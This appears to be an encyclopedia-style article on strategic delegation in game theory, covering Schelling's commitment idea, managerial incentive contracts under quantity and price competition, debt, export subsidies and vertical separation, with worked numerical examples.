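# Strategic delegation: gaining a commitment advantage from agents with different goals

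## Schelling's idea and the game theory it rests on

Strategic delegation means handing a decision to someone whose goals differ from one's own in order to change how a rival behaves. The principal is the person, firm or state whose interests are at stake. The delegate is whoever decides in the principal's place, such as a manager, negotiator, military commander or computer program. The idea is part of game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, and economists have applied it mostly to competition between a few large firms.

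Game theorists argue that an owner who wants profit can gain by hiring a manager who wants something else, and that a government that wants peace can gain by appointing a general who doesn't. A rival who knows who is in charge will plan around that person, and the benefit from the change in the rival's plans can outweigh the harm from the delegate's different goals.

### Thugs, sadists and a worked game

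The best-known statement of the idea is in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) by Thomas Schelling, an American economist who wrote about bargaining and nuclear deterrence. He gives the examples of extortionists who use thugs and sadists to collect their money, and governments that conspicuously hand authority to a commander whose motives everybody knows. In both cases the employer might be unwilling to carry out a threat, or see nothing to gain from it once the threat had failed. A delegate who would carry it out anyway makes the threat believable. Schelling added that a rational player may do well to choose irrational partners or agents.

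He supported the passage with a small game. Column first chooses I or II, and Row sees that choice before choosing i or ii. A third party makes no choice but receives a payoff as a by-product of the other two players' choices.

| | Column plays I | Column plays II |
|---|---|---|
| Answer i | Row 5, Column 3, third party 2 | Row 0, Column 2, third party 1 |
| Answer ii | Row 0, Column 4, third party 1 | Row 1, Column 5, third party 0 |

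Row is at a disadvantage because Column can predict his replies. If Column plays I, Row will answer i to get 5 instead of 0, and Column will get 3. If Column plays II, Row will answer ii to get 1 instead of 0, and Column will get 5. So Column plays II, and Row gets only 1. Row would like to threaten to answer II with i, which would leave Column with 2, but Column knows that carrying out the threat would reduce Row's payoff from 1 to 0.

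Now suppose Row irreversibly hands his move to the third party, who prefers i whatever Column does. Column can get 3 from I or 2 from II, so he plays I, and Row receives 5. Even if Row has to pay the third party's 2 points out of his own winnings, he keeps 3 instead of the 1 he would have got by deciding for himself. Row and the third party disagree only about how to answer II, and Row gains because Column knows the third party will be the one answering and so avoids II.

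Schelling distinguished two ways in which a bargaining agent can bind a principal. First, the principal can give the agent instructions that are hard to change and visible to the other side. If a board has authorised its agent to pay at most $16,000 for a house and cannot meet again for several months, the agent can hold out at that price where a buyer with full authority could not. Second, the principal can bring in an agent with incentives of its own. An insurance company can threaten to sue more convincingly than a motorist settling a claim out of court, because the company has a reputation to protect for later accidents. This second method is strategic delegation proper, since the insurer has a goal that its customer does not share.

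### How this differs from the ordinary agency problem

Most writing about delegation treats different goals as a problem. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), a paper on AI systems that support managers' decisions, summarises the standard view. Delegation saves the principal's attention, but it creates risks when objectives diverge and behaviour is expensive to monitor, a point the paper takes from Jensen and Meckling (1976). It also cites Dessein's 2002 result that handing over a decision is efficient only when the agent's preferences are close enough to the principal's. Political scientists call the corresponding advice, to choose agents who share the principal's goals, the ally principle. Bonuses, audits and careful hiring are all meant to narrow the gap in goals.

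Schelling's principal deliberately looks for an agent whose goals differ from his own. The difference helps him only if his rival reacts to it. If Column had settled on II and would not budge, the third party's answer would leave Row with 0 instead of 1, and with a fee to pay as well. A shopkeeper with no competitors has no use for a manager who loves a price war. Even when there is a rival, the gain from the rival's reaction has to cover the ordinary agency costs. For example, a thug with a useful reputation may also beat people who have paid.

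### Threats, reactions and moving first

A best response is the choice that serves a player best given what the others do. If two friends want to meet at a station and one is waiting at the north gate, the other's best response is to go there too. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, or of plans for every contingency, in which each is a best response to the rest. It is an equilibrium for both friends to go to the north gate, or for both to go to the south gate, because neither gains by switching gates alone.

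Some Nash equilibria depend on threats that a player would not want to carry out. Suppose a parent tells a child that the family will cancel its holiday unless the child tidies the bedroom. If the child believes this and tidies up, neither has a reason to change plans, so the outcome is a Nash equilibrium. But the threat is not credible, because the parent wants the holiday too and would go even if the room were untidy. Subgame perfection rules out such equilibria by requiring plans that each player would still want to follow at every later point in the game, including points that the players never expect to reach. In the subgame perfect equilibrium of this example, the child leaves the room untidy and the family goes on holiday. Brander and Lewis (1986), in *Oligopoly and Financial Structure*, credit the term to Reinhard Selten (1975) and trace the basic idea to Schelling (1956).

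Strategic delegation can avoid this problem. Suppose the parent gives the tickets to a grandmother who hates mess more than she likes the sea, and the child knows this. The child tidies the room and everyone goes on holiday. The parent has made a commitment, a step that binds later behaviour and so changes what others expect.

Many choices are a matter of degree, and for these a player's best response is a curve. Take two households, the Greens and the Browns, who share a lane and must clear it of snow. If the Greens shovel for g hours and the Browns for b, let the Greens' payoff be

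6(g + b) − ½(g + b)² − ½g².

The first two terms are the value of a clear lane, which rises more slowly as the lane gets clearer, and the last term is the toil. The Browns' payoff has the same form. Setting the derivative with respect to g to zero gives the Greens' best choice, g = 3 − b/2. This formula is their reaction curve, which gives their best number of hours for each number the Browns might work. The Browns' curve is b = 3 − g/2. The curves cross at the Nash equilibrium, where each household works 2 hours and gets a payoff of 14.

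Now suppose that the Greens can shovel first, for as long as they choose, and then visibly leave for the weekend. They are then a Stackelberg leader (named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg), a player who moves first, is seen to do so, and can therefore pick the best point on the rival's reaction curve. Their best plan is to work for only 1.2 hours, and the Browns respond by working for 2.4. The Greens' payoff rises to 14.4 and the Browns' falls to about 12.2.

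Doing less is the aggressive move here because it leaves more work to the neighbour, who responds by doing more. Such choices are strategic substitutes, meaning that aggression by one side makes the other less aggressive. With strategic complements, aggression by one side makes the other more aggressive. For example, two parties at neighbouring restaurant tables keep raising their voices to be heard over each other. A party that wanted a calmer evening would benefit from seating its quietest talkers next to the other table.

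### The two-stage delegation game

Economists usually study strategic delegation as a two-stage game. In the first stage, each principal chooses a delegate, or the incentives that the delegate will face. In the second, the delegates observe those choices and play against each other, each pursuing their own goals. The principals judge the result by their own goals. Economists solve the game backwards, first working out how each possible pair of delegates would play and then which delegate each principal would choose.

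In the snowy lane example, suppose both households must start shovelling at the same hour, so that neither can lead. The Greens send their teenage son, who minds snow less than his parents do, so his payoff has 4.8 where theirs has 6. His reaction curve is g = 2.4 − b/2, and it crosses the Browns' curve at 1.2 hours for him and 2.4 for them. These are exactly the hours that would result if the Greens were the Stackelberg leader, so choosing the right delegate has given them the first mover's advantage.

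The gain depends on the Browns knowing that they face the son. If they expect the parents, they will shovel for 2 hours as before. The son will shovel for 1.4 hours, and the Greens' payoff will be about 13.6, less than if the parents had gone out themselves.

The Browns have children too, so they can also send a delegate. If each household picks its best delegate given the other's pick, both send someone whose payoff has 4.5 in place of the 6. Each delegate shovels for an hour and a half, and each household's payoff is about 12.4, compared with 14 without delegates. Neither household can do better by going back to shovelling for itself while the other keeps its delegate, because that delegate would then shovel less.

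### Ways of making a delegate different

The most direct method is to choose an agent for their character, as with the thug or the son. The useful trait can be honesty as well as ferocity. Schelling had heard that in countries without a strong tradition of business morality, firms sometimes choose a few partners or directors from a culture known for honesty.

Pay can give a manager with ordinary tastes different goals from the owner's. If an owner rewards a manager for sales as well as profit, the manager will want more sales than the owner does. *Delegation and the Theory of the Firm* (Vickers, 1985), which opens with Schelling's lines about thugs and sadists, helped bring his idea into the economics of firms, where such incentives became the standard case.

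A company's structure can also give it a commitment advantage. In *Vertical Separation*, Bonanno and Vickers (1988) modelled two manufacturers who can sell directly to consumers or through independent retailers. Selling through a retailer is more profitable because it leads the rival manufacturer to compete less aggressively, and the manufacturer can collect the retailer's profit through a franchise fee.

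Debt is a less obvious way to commit a firm to competing harder, and it doesn't require hiring a new manager. In Brander and Lewis's model, a firm borrows first and then decides how much to produce, before it knows how good the market will be. If the market is bad enough, the firm goes bankrupt and its creditors take whatever it has earned, so shareholders can ignore how far earnings fall short of the debt. Managers acting for those shareholders therefore choose the output that suits a good market, which is normally larger.

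A principal can also choose a delegate who knows less or has less power to agree. Schelling pointed out that a business that passes its bad debts to a collection agency no longer has to hear its debtors' pleas or threats. Trade negotiators whose instructions cover only cheese and cars cannot respond to a threat about some other tariff. He thought genuine ignorance could be an advantage, provided the opponent recognised it and took it into account.

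A principal who delegates to a machine can write down its goal. *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?* (2026) discusses Kolumbus and Nisan's result that users can gain by misreporting their preferences to learning programs that act for them, such as programs that bid in auctions. The program then pursues a goal that its user does not have. These programs are "no-regret" learners, meaning that over time they do about as well as the best single fixed choice would have done. A machine can also provide some of the firmness that Schelling wanted from a commander. According to *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review of research on human behaviour and AI, experiments suggest that delegating to autonomous agents works as a commitment because people cannot change course during the game.

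### Where the views divide

There is no agreement on what sort of delegate a principal should want. In some theories firms gain from aggressive managers, chiefly where they compete on quantity, and in others they gain from softer ones, chiefly where they compete on price. Some economists have argued for central bankers who care more about inflation than the people they serve do, and some writers on negotiation have argued for negotiators who care less about reaching a deal. For international crises, the proposed delegates are hawks and leaders who seem a little mad. Other writers favour delegates who know less or can do less, or delegates built to cooperate with each other. Sceptics reply that most of these arguments fail if the delegate's instructions are secret or the principal can withdraw them.

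Much of the disagreement about aggressive delegates comes from different assumptions about how the rival reacts. A tough delegate helps against a rival who backs down but can hurt against one who responds aggressively, so two models can support opposite advice without either containing a mistake.

A rival who cannot see the mandate has nothing to react to, as with the Greens' son. The commitment is also weaker if the principal can withdraw the mandate. Row's surrender of his move had to be irreversible, and Schelling warned that contractual commitments are often weaker than they look, because the other side may be able to find the third party and buy a release. Fulghieri and Nagarajan examined this weakness in debt contracts in *Financial Contracts as Lasting Commitments* (1992). They found that renegotiation may undo the commitment when the parties have the same information, but generally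 does not when their information differs. For AI agents, this problem bears directly on safety. An agent is corrigible if its principal can correct it, overrule it or shut it down, and a rival who knows this may simply wait for the principal to overrule the agent.

When both sides delegate, they can both end up worse off or both end up better off. The two households on the lane would gladly sign an agreement to leave their children at home. Bonanno and Vickers's manufacturers would not want such an agreement, since selling through independent retailers is in their collective as well as individual interest, partly because it helps them to collude. Their customers would have reason to object to the arrangement.

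## The case for aggressive managers when firms compete on quantity

In *Delegation and the theory of the firm*, Vickers pointed out that when firms react to each other, the firm that aims to maximise profit may not earn the most. This is a gap in economists' common argument that firms can be assumed to maximise profit because competition drives out those that don't.

His example is a monopolist, firm B, that faces a possible entrant, firm A. If A enters, B's managers must either fight a price war or share the market, and A makes money only if they share. Suppose B earns 10 while it is alone, 5 if it shares and 2 if it fights. Managers who want profit will share once A has entered. A's owners can foresee this, so A enters and B earns 5. Managers who care more about keeping customers than about profit will fight. If A's owners know that B has managers like these, A stays out and B earns 10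 without having to fight.

Entry is a yes-or-no decision, much like the threats that interested Schelling. More often the firms are already in the market and aggression is a matter of degree. Vickers treated this case too, with managers who care about output as well as profit. Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, put sales revenue in the place of output and asked what happens when owners are unsure of their costs. They seem to have reached the idea independently, since Fershtman and Judd's 1984 discussion paper of the same title came out a year before Vickers's article. Sklivas (1987), in *The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives*, worked through competition on quantity and competition on price side by side. He found that firms competing on quantity end up closer to perfect competition when their owners choose the managers' incentives. (When firms compete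 on price the advice is reversed, as the next section explains.)

### What a bonus for sales does to output

Two firms make the same product. Each decides how much to produce, and the price then settles at whatever level clears the market. Economists call this Cournot competition, after the nineteenth-century French economist Antoine Augustin Cournot. It fits industries in which firms must commit themselves to a level of capacity before they sell. If the firms produce q₁ and q₂, and Q is the total, the price is

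p = a − bQ,

and each unit costs c to make.

Each owner hires a manager and announces a contract that the rival can see. The manager's objective is α × profit + (1 − α) × sales revenue, where α is the weight on profit. At α = 1, the manager wants what the owner wants. The contract also includes a fixed payment, which the owner adjusts so that the manager earns no more than another job would pay. The owner can therefore judge each value of α by the true profit it brings.

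Profit is (p − c)q and sales revenue is pq, so the manager's objective simplifies:

α(p − c)q + (1 − α)pq = (p − αc)q.

This is the profit of a firm whose unit cost is αc. A manager with an α of 0.5 behaves like an ordinary profit maximiser who believes each unit costs half what it really does. Ritz (2005), in *Strategic incentives for market share*, notes that Vickers's bonus on output is equivalent. A bonus of (1 − α)c per unit also lowers the manager's perceived unit cost to αc.

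Setting the derivative of manager 1's objective to zero gives the reaction curve

q₁ = (a − α₁c − bq₂) / 2b.

Manager 2's curve has the same form. A lower α shifts a manager's curve outwards and leaves its slope alone, so the manager produces more at every level of the rival's output. The curves slope downwards, which makes the two outputs strategic substitutes. They cross where

q₁ = (a − 2α₁c + α₂c) / 3b and p = (a + α₁c + α₂c) / 3.

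A cut in α₁ thus raises firm 1's output and lowers firm 2's. It also lowers the price, because firm 2's output falls by only half as much as firm 1's rises.

It remains to find the owner's best α. Firm 1's true profit is (p − c)q₁. Substituting the two expressions above and setting the derivative with respect to α₁ to zero gives

α₁ = (6c − a − α₂c) / 4c.

### One owner delegates

Let a = 120, b = 1 and c = 20. If both managers maximise profit, each firm produces 33.3 units. The price is 53.3, and each firm earns 1,111.

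Now suppose that only firm 1's owner can change a manager's incentives. With these numbers, the owner's rule is α₁ = −α₂/4, and α₂ is 1, so the best profit weight is −0.25. The manager's perceived cost is then −5, so the manager acts as if production were free and each unit brought in 5 on top of its price. A fairly ordinary contract that rewards the manager with sales revenue plus a bonus of 5 per unit would have the same effect, even though a negative weight on profit looks perverse.

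Manager 1's reaction curve moves from 50 − q₂/2 to 62.5 − q₂/2. It now crosses the rival's curve where firm 1 produces 50 units and firm 2 produces 25. The price falls to 45. Each firm earns 25 per unit, so firm 1's profit is 1,250 and firm 2's is 625.

Firm 1 would also choose 50 units as a Stackelberg leader, so the sales bonus gives it the first mover's advantage without requiring it to move first. A profit-maximizing manager who merely planned to sell 50 units would not achieve this, because the rival would know that the manager's best reply to 25 units is 37.5 and so would not cut its own output to 25.

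When each firm produces 33.3 units, firm 1 would gain nothing from slightly raising its output if firm 2's output stayed fixed, because 33.3 is already its best response. But firm 2 cuts its output by half a unit for each unit firm 1 adds, which keeps the price 0.5 higher than it would otherwise be on everything firm 1 sells. Firm 1's owner should therefore lower the manager's perceived cost until it is below the true cost by half of the firm's output (with b = 1). At 50 units the gap is 25, so the perceived cost is −5 when the true cost is 20.

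### Both owners delegate

Firm 2's owner can make the same calculation. If both owners choose α, firm 1's best choice is α₁ = −α₂/4 and firm 2's is α₂ = −α₁/4. The only pair that satisfies both equations is α₁ = α₂ = 0, so each manager cares only about sales revenue and ignores costs. Each firm produces 40 units, the price is 40, and each firm earns 20 × 40 = 800.

The table gives the firms' profits when the owners first decide whether to delegate and then choose the best α for their situation.

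| | Firm 2 maximises profit | Firm 2 delegates |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 maximises profit | Firm 1 earns 1,111, firm 2 earns 1,111 | Firm 1 earns 625, firm 2 earns 1,250 |
| Firm 1 delegates | Firm 1 earns 1,250, firm 2 earns 625 | Firm 1 earns 800, firm 2 earns 800 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by making a particular choice, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither made it. Firm 1 earns 1,250 by delegating instead of 1,111 if firm 2 maximises profit, and 800 instead of 625 if firm 2 delegates. So both delegate, and each earns 311 less than if sales bonuses did not exist.

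An owner who sees the trap cannot escape it alone. If firm 1 goes back to α = 1 while firm 2's manager still has an α of 0, firm 1's profit drops from 800 to 711. The owners could escape together by agreeing on contracts that make their managers less aggressive, and could even use α to run a cartel. With α at 2.25 in both firms, managers would treat each unit as costing 45, and each firm would produce 25 units and earn 1,250. But either owner could then gain by cutting the manager's α, secretly or openly, and competition authorities disapprove of such agreements.

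Delegation hurts the owners but benefits consumers. Consumer surplus is the difference between what buyers would have been willing to pay and what they do pay. Here it is half the square of total output, so it rises by 44 per cent, from 2,222 to 3,200. Consumers gain 978, while the two firms together lose 622. The example also fits Sklivas's comparison with perfect competition, which would bring the price down to the cost of 20. Delegation takes it two-fifths of the way there, from 53.3 to 40.

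How much consumers benefit depends on what the firms know about each other. Merzoni (2000), in *Strategic delegation in cournot oligopoly with incomplete information*, found that consumers may not gain at all when information is incomplete. With linear demand, delegation lowers industry output in any given state of the world. Average output rises only because the better states become more likely.

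### Why owners don't simply fix the output

If firm 1's owner wants 50 units and everything is known in advance, writing "produce 50 units" into the manager's contract seems more direct than offering a sales bonus. But if both owners could bind their managers to a number at the same time, delegation would no longer change the outcome. Each owner would in effect be choosing the firm's output, as in the ordinary Cournot game, so each firm would again produce 33.3 units and earn a profit of 1,111.

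Uncertainty gives owners a reason to prefer incentives to a fixed output. Suppose owners write contracts now, but managers learn the cost of each unit only later. If an owner fixed output now, the firm would make the same number of units whether they turned out cheap or expensive. An incentive scheme lets the manager adjust output to the actual cost and still commits the firm to compete more aggressively than a profit maximiser would.

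Uncertainty about costs also limits how aggressive the manager should be. Fershtman and Judd found that it brings α closer to 1, though less so if the two firms' costs tend to move together. To see why in the running example, suppose each firm's unit cost is either 10 or 30 with equal probability, so that it is still 20 on average, and both managers learn both costs before they produce. A manager with an α of 0 ignores costs and would make 40 units whether the cost was 10 or 30. The owner would like more units when the cost is low and fewer when it is high, and can get this by giving profit some weight. If the two firms' costs are independent, the owners' best choices are α = 0.25 instead of 0.

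If the firms always have the same cost, α is 0.24. When one firm's costs are high, its rival's are too, so the rival produces less and the price is higher. This makes it a little less important for the manager to cut back. Correlation has a small effect in this example, much smaller than that of uncertainty itself.

### Monopoly and crowded markets

A monopolist has no rival that could cut output in response, so a sales bonus only pushes its output above the most profitable level. The entry example is consistent with this because the entrant is a potential rival.

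With very many firms the case for delegation fades too, for a different reason. If n identical firms compete and all their owners delegate, each owner's best choice is to set the manager's perceived cost below the true cost by

(n − 1)(a − c) / (n² + 1).

For n = 1 this is zero. In the running example it is 20 for two or three firms, about 9 for ten firms and about 1 for a hundred. The profit weight rises accordingly, from 0 with two or three firms to 0.55 with ten and 0.95 with a hundred. When a small firm expands, its rivals together cut their output by almost as much. This benefits the firm by raising the price on its own sales, but it gains little because it sells so little.

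In this model, strategic delegation therefore applies to industries with a few large firms. The reaction curves must also slope downwards, which they do with a straight-line demand curve and most others that economists use, but Ritz's analysis rules out demand that is too sharply curved.

### Other contracts, and whether the contract matters

Owners don't have to reward a mix of profit and sales, or make that mix linear, so one might suspect that the theorists chose this contract because it gave them their result. But Fershtman and Judd argued more broadly that a principal will generally distort an agent's incentives when the agent competes with the agents of other principals. Ritz, who also adds the parts of the contract together, admits that he does so for convenience and doesn't claim that such contracts are the best possible. He defends them as a natural class that resembles the pay schemes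 companies report.

Later work on other contracts supports the broad conclusion, but the numbers depend on the contract. Ritz studied managers who care about profit and market share. A sales bonus makes a manager more aggressive without changing how much the manager cuts output when the rival expands. A market-share bonus also makes the manager more aggressive, but it reduces that cut. The more a firm already produces, the less an extra unit adds to its share, so its manager has less reason to change output in response to the rival. In the linear case, the manager cuts output by about 0.41 units for each unit the rival adds, compared with 0.5 under a sales bonus. Each owner therefore gains less from having an aggressive manager, and both choose milder contracts. Both firms still earn less than they would without delegates, but the loss is smaller than under sales bonuses.

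Owners can also pay managers for outperforming the rival firm. *Managerial delegation theory revisited*, by Fanti, Gori and Sodini, reviews contracts in which the manager's bonus depends on both the firm's own profit and the rival's. Here too, both owners delegate and end up worse off than if neither had. Solving the running example for each type of contract gives the following results.

| The manager cares about | Units per firm | Price | Profit per firm |
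|---|---|---|---|
| Profit only | 33.3 | 53.3 | 1,111 |
| Own profit less a third of the rival's | 37.5 | 45.0 | 938 |
| Profit and market share | 38.7 | 42.7 | 876 |
| Profit and sales | 40.0 | 40.0 | 800 |

Perhaps surprisingly, a manager who wants the rival to do badly produces the mildest contest of the three, again because of the slope of the reaction curve. When the rival expands, a lower price hurts it on more units. This gives the manager a new motive to keep output up, so the manager cuts output by only a third of a unit for each unit the rival adds. The rival therefore gains little by expanding to make the manager cut back. According to Fanti and colleagues' survey, owners who can choose freely among these schemes will choose the one based on relative profit.

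The objection about arbitrary contracts is therefore partly right. In this kind of market, an owner wants an aggressive manager whenever the rival's manager will respond by producing less, whatever the contract. But the available contracts strongly affect how aggressive the manager should be and how much the firms lose. If owners could hire managers who never reacted to anything, they would get the ordinary Cournot result, for the same reason as owners who fix outputs directly.

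Fanti and colleagues also question the assumption that the owner sets the contract and the manager can only accept or reject it. Executives usually bargain over their pay. When the model allows for this, the equilibrium depends on the managers' bargaining power, and owners may prefer not to delegate. Part of the classical result therefore depends on owners having more bargaining power than the managers they hire.

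An owner can leave the contract alone and look for a manager with a useful bias. *Our product is unique* (Buchen, Hartmann and Palermo, 2021) considers managers who believe that their firm's product is more distinctive than it is. Such managers worry less about the rival's output and produce more. Delegating to them does not always hurt both firms, because the better firm can gain if the products are close substitutes and one is of higher quality. For example, suppose two products are 90 per cent of the way to being perfect substitutes, and buyers value one of them 10 per cent more at the outset. By the paper's formulas, when both firms hire their best biased managers, the stronger firm's profit rises by about 5 per cent and the weaker firm's falls by about a third. A firm with an edge over its competitors might therefore favour delegation, even though evenly matched firms would both prefer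 to avoid it.

### Debt and export subsidies

Both of these commit a firm to a higher output without any change to the manager's contract, and both lead to the same dilemma.

A small change to the running example shows the effect of debt that Brander and Lewis described. Let a be 140 in a strong market and 100 in a weak one, with equal chances, so that the average is still 120. Suppose a firm has to repay 1,000 and will fail in a weak market. Its shareholders get nothing in that case, so they want the output that is best in a strong market. Raising a by 20 shifts the reaction curve as much as cutting the unit cost by 20, so the indebted firm behaves exactly like a firm whose manager has an α of 0.

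If both firms borrow 1,000 on these terms, each produces 40 units. Each makes 1,600 in a strong market and nothing in a weak one, an average of 800. If only one firm borrows, it makes 1,244 on average and its rival makes 711. The lenders know the risk and charge for it, so the original owners keep the average gain or bear the average loss. Each firm does better by borrowing, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither borrowed. The example leaves out the costs of bankruptcy, which in practice would make borrowing an expensive way to appear aggressive.

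With an export subsidy, the principal is a government and the delegate is the country's exporter. In *Export Subsidies and International Market Share Rivalry*, Brander and Spencer (1984) wanted to explain why governments pay firms to sell goods cheaply to foreigners. In their basic model, two firms from different countries compete on quantity in a third country. Each government first sets a subsidy per unit, and the firms then choose their outputs. Each government aims to maximize its exporter's profit minus the cost of the subsidy to taxpayers.

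The subsidy is a transfer within the country, so it makes the country richer only by changing what the foreign firm expects. Brander and Spencer proved that the best subsidy raises the home firm's output to that of a Stackelberg leader. With linear demand, the best subsidy per unit is b times half the firm's output. If only one government subsidises in the running example, its best subsidy is 25 per unit, which lowers the exporter's cost from 20 to −5, just as the lone owner's contract did. The exporter sells 50 units and makes 2,500 including the subsidy, the taxpayer pays 1,250, and the country is left with 1,250. If both governments subsidise, each pays 20 per unit and each country is left with 800.

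The importing country may also take a share through a tariff. In the linear case, its best tariff equals the sum of the two subsidies, and the subsidies raise its tariff revenue by 30 per cent.

Brander and Spencer assume that governments can make a subsidy credible, perhaps because they have a reputation to maintain. They warn that raising the money may cost the economy more than the subsidy itself. Exporting countries have a reason to agree not to subsidise, but also a reason to cheat on that agreement, so Brander and Spencer expected international trade rules to need regular reinforcement.

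Share prices offer fairly weak support for models like Brander and Spencer's, in which an export subsidy is worth most where there are large profits to be captured from rivals. In November 1997, American exporters faced news that the World Trade Organization might force the United States to drop an export subsidy. *Market Reactions to Export Subsidies* (Desai and Hines, 2004) found that the exporters' share prices fell sharply, and that firms with high profit margins were among those hurt. Desai and Hines regard the second finding as consistent with such models. But shareholders lose when a subsidy ends whether or not it had been making foreign firms hold back, and exporters' share prices cannot show whether the subsidy had been worth its cost to the country as a whole.

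## The case for softer managers when firms compete on price

A sales bonus usually backfires when firms set their prices and let customers decide how much to buy. Economists call this Bertrand competition. The model suits products that are similar but not identical, such as two brands of coffee. If one firm cuts its price, the other tends to cut too, and both earn less on each unit they sell. Each owner therefore wants a manager who keeps the price up, because the rival is then likely to raise its own.

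Fershtman and Judd argued for this in the same article in which they argued for sales bonuses. In their Theorem 5, owners whose firms sell differentiated products and compete on price set the profit weight α above 1. The weight on sales is then negative, so at any given profit, a manager who sells more earns less.

### One soft manager, then two

Suppose that firm 1 sells 100 − 2p₁ + p₂ units at prices p₁ and p₂, that firm 2's demand has the same form, and that each unit costs 20. A firm that raises its price by 1 loses two units of sales, one of them to its rival. As in the quantity model, a manager with profit weight α acts as if each unit cost 20α. Manager 1's reaction curve is

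p₁ = 25 + 10α₁ + p₂/4.

Firm 1's best-response curve slopes upwards, so if firm 2 raises its price by 1, firm 1 raises its own by 0.25. When both managers maximise profit, each firm charges 46.67 and earns 1,422.

A sales bonus would hurt both firms here. With α₁ at 0.8, firm 1 would charge 44.53 and firm 2 would cut its price to 46.13. Firm 1's profit would fall to 1,400 and firm 2's to 1,366.

Suppose firm 1's owner chooses the best α while firm 2 keeps an ordinary manager. Firm 2 will match a quarter of any price rise by firm 1, so firm 1 loses only 1.75 units of sales for each 1 it adds to its price, instead of 2. Firm 1's best price is 48.57, which its manager chooses when α is 1.18. Firm 2 then raises its price to 47.14. Firm 1 earns 1,429 and firm 2 earns 1,473. Firm 2 gains more, even though its owner changed nothing, because its rival now charges more and it can win customers by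 staying slightly cheaper.

If both owners delegate, both choose an α of 1.18, the price is 49.09, and each firm earns 1,481.

| | Firm 2 maximises profit | Firm 2 delegates |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 maximises profit | Firm 1 earns 1,422, firm 2 earns 1,422 | Firm 1 earns 1,473, firm 2 earns 1,429 |
| Firm 1 delegates | Firm 1 earns 1,429, firm 2 earns 1,473 | Firm 1 earns 1,481, firm 2 earns 1,481 |

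Delegating is again the better choice whatever the rival does, but this time both firms earn more than they would if neither delegated. A soft manager adds less than 8 to the profit of the firm that hires him and more than 50 to the rival's. If finding such a manager cost 10, neither owner would hire one, even though both would be better off if both did.

The same calculation works for any linear demand. If raising its price by 1 loses a firm b units of sales and gains its rival d units, the owner wants the manager's perceived cost to exceed the true cost by d²/(2b²) times the firm's profit per unit. In the example, this fraction is an eighth. It is positive whenever the two products compete, which is why α is above 1.

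Customers pay for this. Consumer surplus falls by 253 when both firms delegate, while the firms together gain 118.

### Why the advice reverses

*Multimarket Oligopoly* (Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer, 1983) distinguishes strategic substitutes from strategic complements, a distinction that explains the reversal. It depends on how one firm's aggression changes the other's marginal profitability, meaning the extra profit the other firm would make by being slightly more aggressive itself.

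Quantities are strategic substitutes when demand is linear, because a rival's expansion makes an extra unit less profitable. Prices are strategic complements, because a rival's price cut leaves the firm with fewer customers, so the firm gives up less revenue on existing sales if it cuts its own price too. In both cases the owner wants the rival to compete less aggressively. An aggressive manager achieves this under strategic substitutes, and a soft one does under strategic complements.

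In 1984 Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole classified early commitments, such as investments in capacity, by whether they make the firm tougher or softer in later competition and by how an established rival responds to toughness.

| | Rival backs down (substitutes) | Rival gets tougher too (complements) |
|---|---|---|
| The commitment makes the firm tougher | Make it: "top dog" | Avoid it: "puppy dog" |
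| The commitment makes the firm softer | Avoid it: "lean and hungry look" | Make it: "fat cat" |

*The Fudenberg-Tirole Taxonomy*, a teaching page, illustrates the strategies with a firm that might enter a market against Sony. A top dog enters on a large scale to keep Sony out, while a fat cat enters with a small capacity so that Sony does not feel threatened.

When firms compete on quantity, a sales bonus is a top dog commitment. When they compete on price, an owner can play the puppy dog by withholding the bonus, or the fat cat by penalising sales. The best export policy also reverses, from a subsidy to a tax. If firm 1 were an exporter competing on price abroad, its government would do best to tax it 3.57 a unit.

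The scheme assumes that the commitment does not directly shift the rival's reaction curve, which von Ungern-Sternberg (1999) calls a very restrictive assumption in *A Note on Fat Cats and Puppy Dogs*. Without it, the neat split between substitutes and complements no longer holds. An ordinary pay contract seems to satisfy this assumption, since the rival's manager cares about the resulting price, not the contract itself. Hiring the rival's best salesman as one's delegate would violate it, because that also changes what the rival can do.

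### Independent retailers as soft delegates

The independent retailers that Bonanno and Vickers modelled are soft delegates too. Pagnozzi and Piccolo (2010) describe the mechanism in *Vertical Separation with Private Contracts*. The manufacturer charges the retailer a wholesale price above production cost. The retailer passes some of this markup on to customers, and rival retailers that know the wholesale price raise their own prices in response.

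In the example, each manufacturer would charge its retailer 23.64 for a unit that costs 20 to make. The retailer then sets a price of 49.09, just as the soft manager did. The manufacturer collects the retailer's profit of 1,296 as a franchise fee and makes another 185 from the wholesale markup, for a total of 1,481. A manufacturer selling directly could announce a price of 49.09, but nobody should believe it, because if its rival charged 49.09 it would earn the most by charging 47.27.

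Manufacturers can also give each retailer an exclusive territory, so that retailers of the same brand do not compete for the same shoppers. *Vertical Restraints and Producers' Competition* (1988) finds that such territories raise consumer prices with or without franchise fees. *The Role of Exclusive Territories in Producers' Competition* (1994) finds that they can raise producers' profits even without fees, despite double marginalisation, in which the manufacturer and the retailer each add a markup and the price can end up too high for the manufacturer's own good.

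In the running example, if each manufacturer sold through one exclusive retailer and could charge no fee, it would earn 1,037, compared with 1,422 from selling directly. When a firm in the example raises its price, half the sales it loses go to its rival. In this model, that share has to exceed about 70 per cent before selling through retailers without a fee is more profitable than selling directly.

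Petrol stations provide some evidence. Slade (1998), in *Strategic Motives for Vertical Separation*, studied contracts between integrated oil companies and their branded stations in Vancouver and found that operators were more likely to have the authority to set their own prices at stations where separation could improve the margin. This fits the strategic account better than higher prices alone would, because separation can raise prices even if rivals don't compete less aggressively. In Wilson's model, in *Vertical Separation Increases Gasoline Prices*, separate stations charge more because of double marginalisation and because their operators' effort shifts demand.

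Cooper, Froeb and colleagues (2005), in *Vertical Restrictions and Antitrust Policy*, accept that such arrangements can harm competition in theory, but they regard the predictions of this whole family of models as fragile because they depend on the details of how firms interact. Pagnozzi and Piccolo's comparison supports this view on one point. If retailers compete on quantity, visible contracts lead manufacturers to lower their wholesale prices, which leaves the manufacturers worse off.

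### Contracts that cancel the difference

The reversal looks less dramatic when owners can choose better contracts. Miller and Pazgal (2001), in *The equivalence of price and quantity competition with delegation*, studied relative-profit contracts that can put positive or negative weight on the rival's profit. Under these contracts, if demand is linear and unit costs are constant, final prices and quantities are the same whether both managers choose prices, both choose quantities, or one chooses a price and the other a quantity.

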